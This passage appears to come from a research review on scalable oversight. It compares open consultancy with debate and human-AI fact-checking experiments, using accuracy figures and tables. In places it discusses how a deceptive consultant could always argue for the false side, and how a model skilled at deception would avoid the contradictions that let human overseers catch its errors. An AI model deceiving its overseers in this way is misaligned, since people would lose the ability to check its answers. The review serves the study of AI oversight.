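Two of the ten people without AI help scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much more among these ten than in the main groups, which would make sense if seeing GPT-4's answers pulled both good and bad researchers toward its score of 75%.

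### A strategy that works only with a weaker model

These results raise the question of why people did beat the model in 2022. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the earlier transcripts. On the MMLU exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. The researchers suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The conversations might also have been shorter because the questions were easier, so the transcripts alone don't prove this explanation.

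The 2022 scores fit the explanation closely. Unaided participants scored 57.2% on four-option questions, as they would if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. With the model's help, they scored 75.4%. They would have scored about 76% by keeping the answers they knew and copying the model on the others, if the model was right on 57.2% of those, its average for direct answers. This estimate is probably a little high, since the model may have done worse on questions that people found hard, but it shows that people could have beaten the model without catching any of its errors by questioning it.

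With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy would score about 97%, two points more than the model alone. Once the model also knows everything the person knows, the advantage disappears. On QuALITY, the reading test, the number of messages was not clearly related to accuracy. Participants had no time to read the whole story, so they could seldom rely on already knowing the answer.

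### Later experiments with human judges

In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant, and they repeated this in the 2026 version. They also cautioned that they had tested only simple protocols and two-option questions, so their results were little evidence about scalable oversight in general. They had not tested a debate with several turns, for example.

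Later debate experiments with human judges do not settle the question, because they assigned the consultant's side at random. The results for individual groups in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* imply that judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant, GPT-4o, argued for the truth, and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates stayed the same, open consultancy would match debate's 70.1% once GPT-4o chose the correct side about 70% of the time, and would reach 79% if GPT-4o chose correctly 90% of the time.

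Even after debates, Carro and colleagues' human judges scored far below the 85% that Claude Sonnet 4 reached on claims from the same dataset without any arguments. Claude Opus 4.5, the newer model that argued both sides of the debates, would presumably do at least as well alone. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised their accuracy only to 65.3%. Debate improved these people's judgment, but a user who only wanted correct answers would have done better asking a model. Elasky and colleagues found an advantage for debate over open consultancy, but their judges were models.

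The result closest to an exception comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and trained an AI system to check them against web sources. The system rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those ratings that agreed. People took over the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 0.62 or lower.

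| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One unaided person (average) | 75.1% |
| Unaided people, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people voting on the 280 sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence voting on the 280 sentences | 91.3% |

People and AI together clearly beat the AI alone here. With the AI's score as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, the best combination closed 0.29 of the gap. With the average unaided person as the floor, it closed 0.65, but the AI alone closed 0.51. The researchers picked the 0.62 threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, which probably raised the scores slightly. People and AI together also beat the AI alone at many other thresholds.

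Jain and colleagues compared different kinds of help on the 280 sentences. Individual raters averaged 69.3% unaided and 73.3% when they saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations. Showing only this evidence worked significantly better than showing the AI's verdict and confidence, a minimal form of open consultancy. It also worked better than a one-turn debate. But they report no significant advantage over showing the verdict together with the evidence and reasoning, which is closer to what a consultant would provide. The comparison also covers only sentences that were difficult for the AI, so it does not fully answer Recchia and colleagues.

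Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows why less help worked better. When the AI was right, raters who saw only the evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did about as well as unaided raters. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly worse when it was wrong. In a later round, however, practiced raters scored 82.7% unaided on the full set, and the evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences.

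Results from 2026 are mixed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing legal cases with an AI assistant generally did better than either unaided people or the assistant alone, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Because these people were consulting a model, their success makes open consultancy a harder baseline to beat. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found more deference on 122 questions the AI was unsure about. People shown the AI's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones.

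Combining human and AI answers is also difficult without knowing which to trust. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people scored 62.5% and the model 65.3%, but they often got different questions wrong. Someone who always knew which answer to pick would have scored more than ten points above either. The researchers' methods for choosing between them added little.

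### Whether open consultancy is a fair baseline

The main argument for open consultancy is that people already use models this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer of a deployed model is often one person deciding whether to accept its answer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. A developer would need a reason to pay for a more elaborate protocol, and an obvious one would be that it produces better results than a simple consultation.

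Recchia and colleagues add that judges in any protocol may know or guess what the model would answer. A person assessing whether a generally reliable model is telling the truth about its own goals could start out inclined to believe it. They therefore suggest showing judges the model's usual answer first in some experiments, then testing whether the protocol can overcome the resulting bias.

The main objection to open consultancy is that it benefits from the honesty of current models, which oversight should not assume. In a reply to *Open Consultancy*, a researcher behind the earlier debate experiments pointed out that people who simply defer to an accurate model are "not supervising it at all". The researcher also defended random assignment because it makes the amount of useful information a protocol gives the judge easier to see.

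The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much depends on the model. Participants were right about 82% of the time when its recorded answer was right and 37.5% when it was wrong. The next table assumes that these rates stay the same as the model becomes more or less truthful:

| Share of answers the model gets right | Accepting every answer | Participants questioning the model |
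|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 78% |
| 75% | 75% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 25% | 25% | 49% |

The participants would do better than blind acceptance if the model were right less than about 68% of the time. Their checking looks harmful with an honest, accurate model but would offer some protection against a deceptive one. The lower rows are probably too optimistic, though, because many participants found errors by catching contradictions, and a model that was good at deception would avoid contradictions.

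Roger's original version of open consultancy relies on training the consultant to be as convincing as possible, not on the model's goodwill. Recchia and colleagues used models without this training and acknowledge that Roger's version would be harder to beat. But if non-experts find false arguments as convincing as true ones, as Khan warned, a dishonest consultant could choose the wrong side every time, while assigning sides at random would make it argue for the truth half the time.

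The researcher who defended random assignment also thought the two approaches might converge in practice. If people focus on cases where a model is likely to be wrong, the model's accuracy on those cases moves back toward 50%. When Jain and colleagues selected difficult sentences, the AI's accuracy similarly fell from 87.7% on the full set to 60.5% on the sentences people rated.
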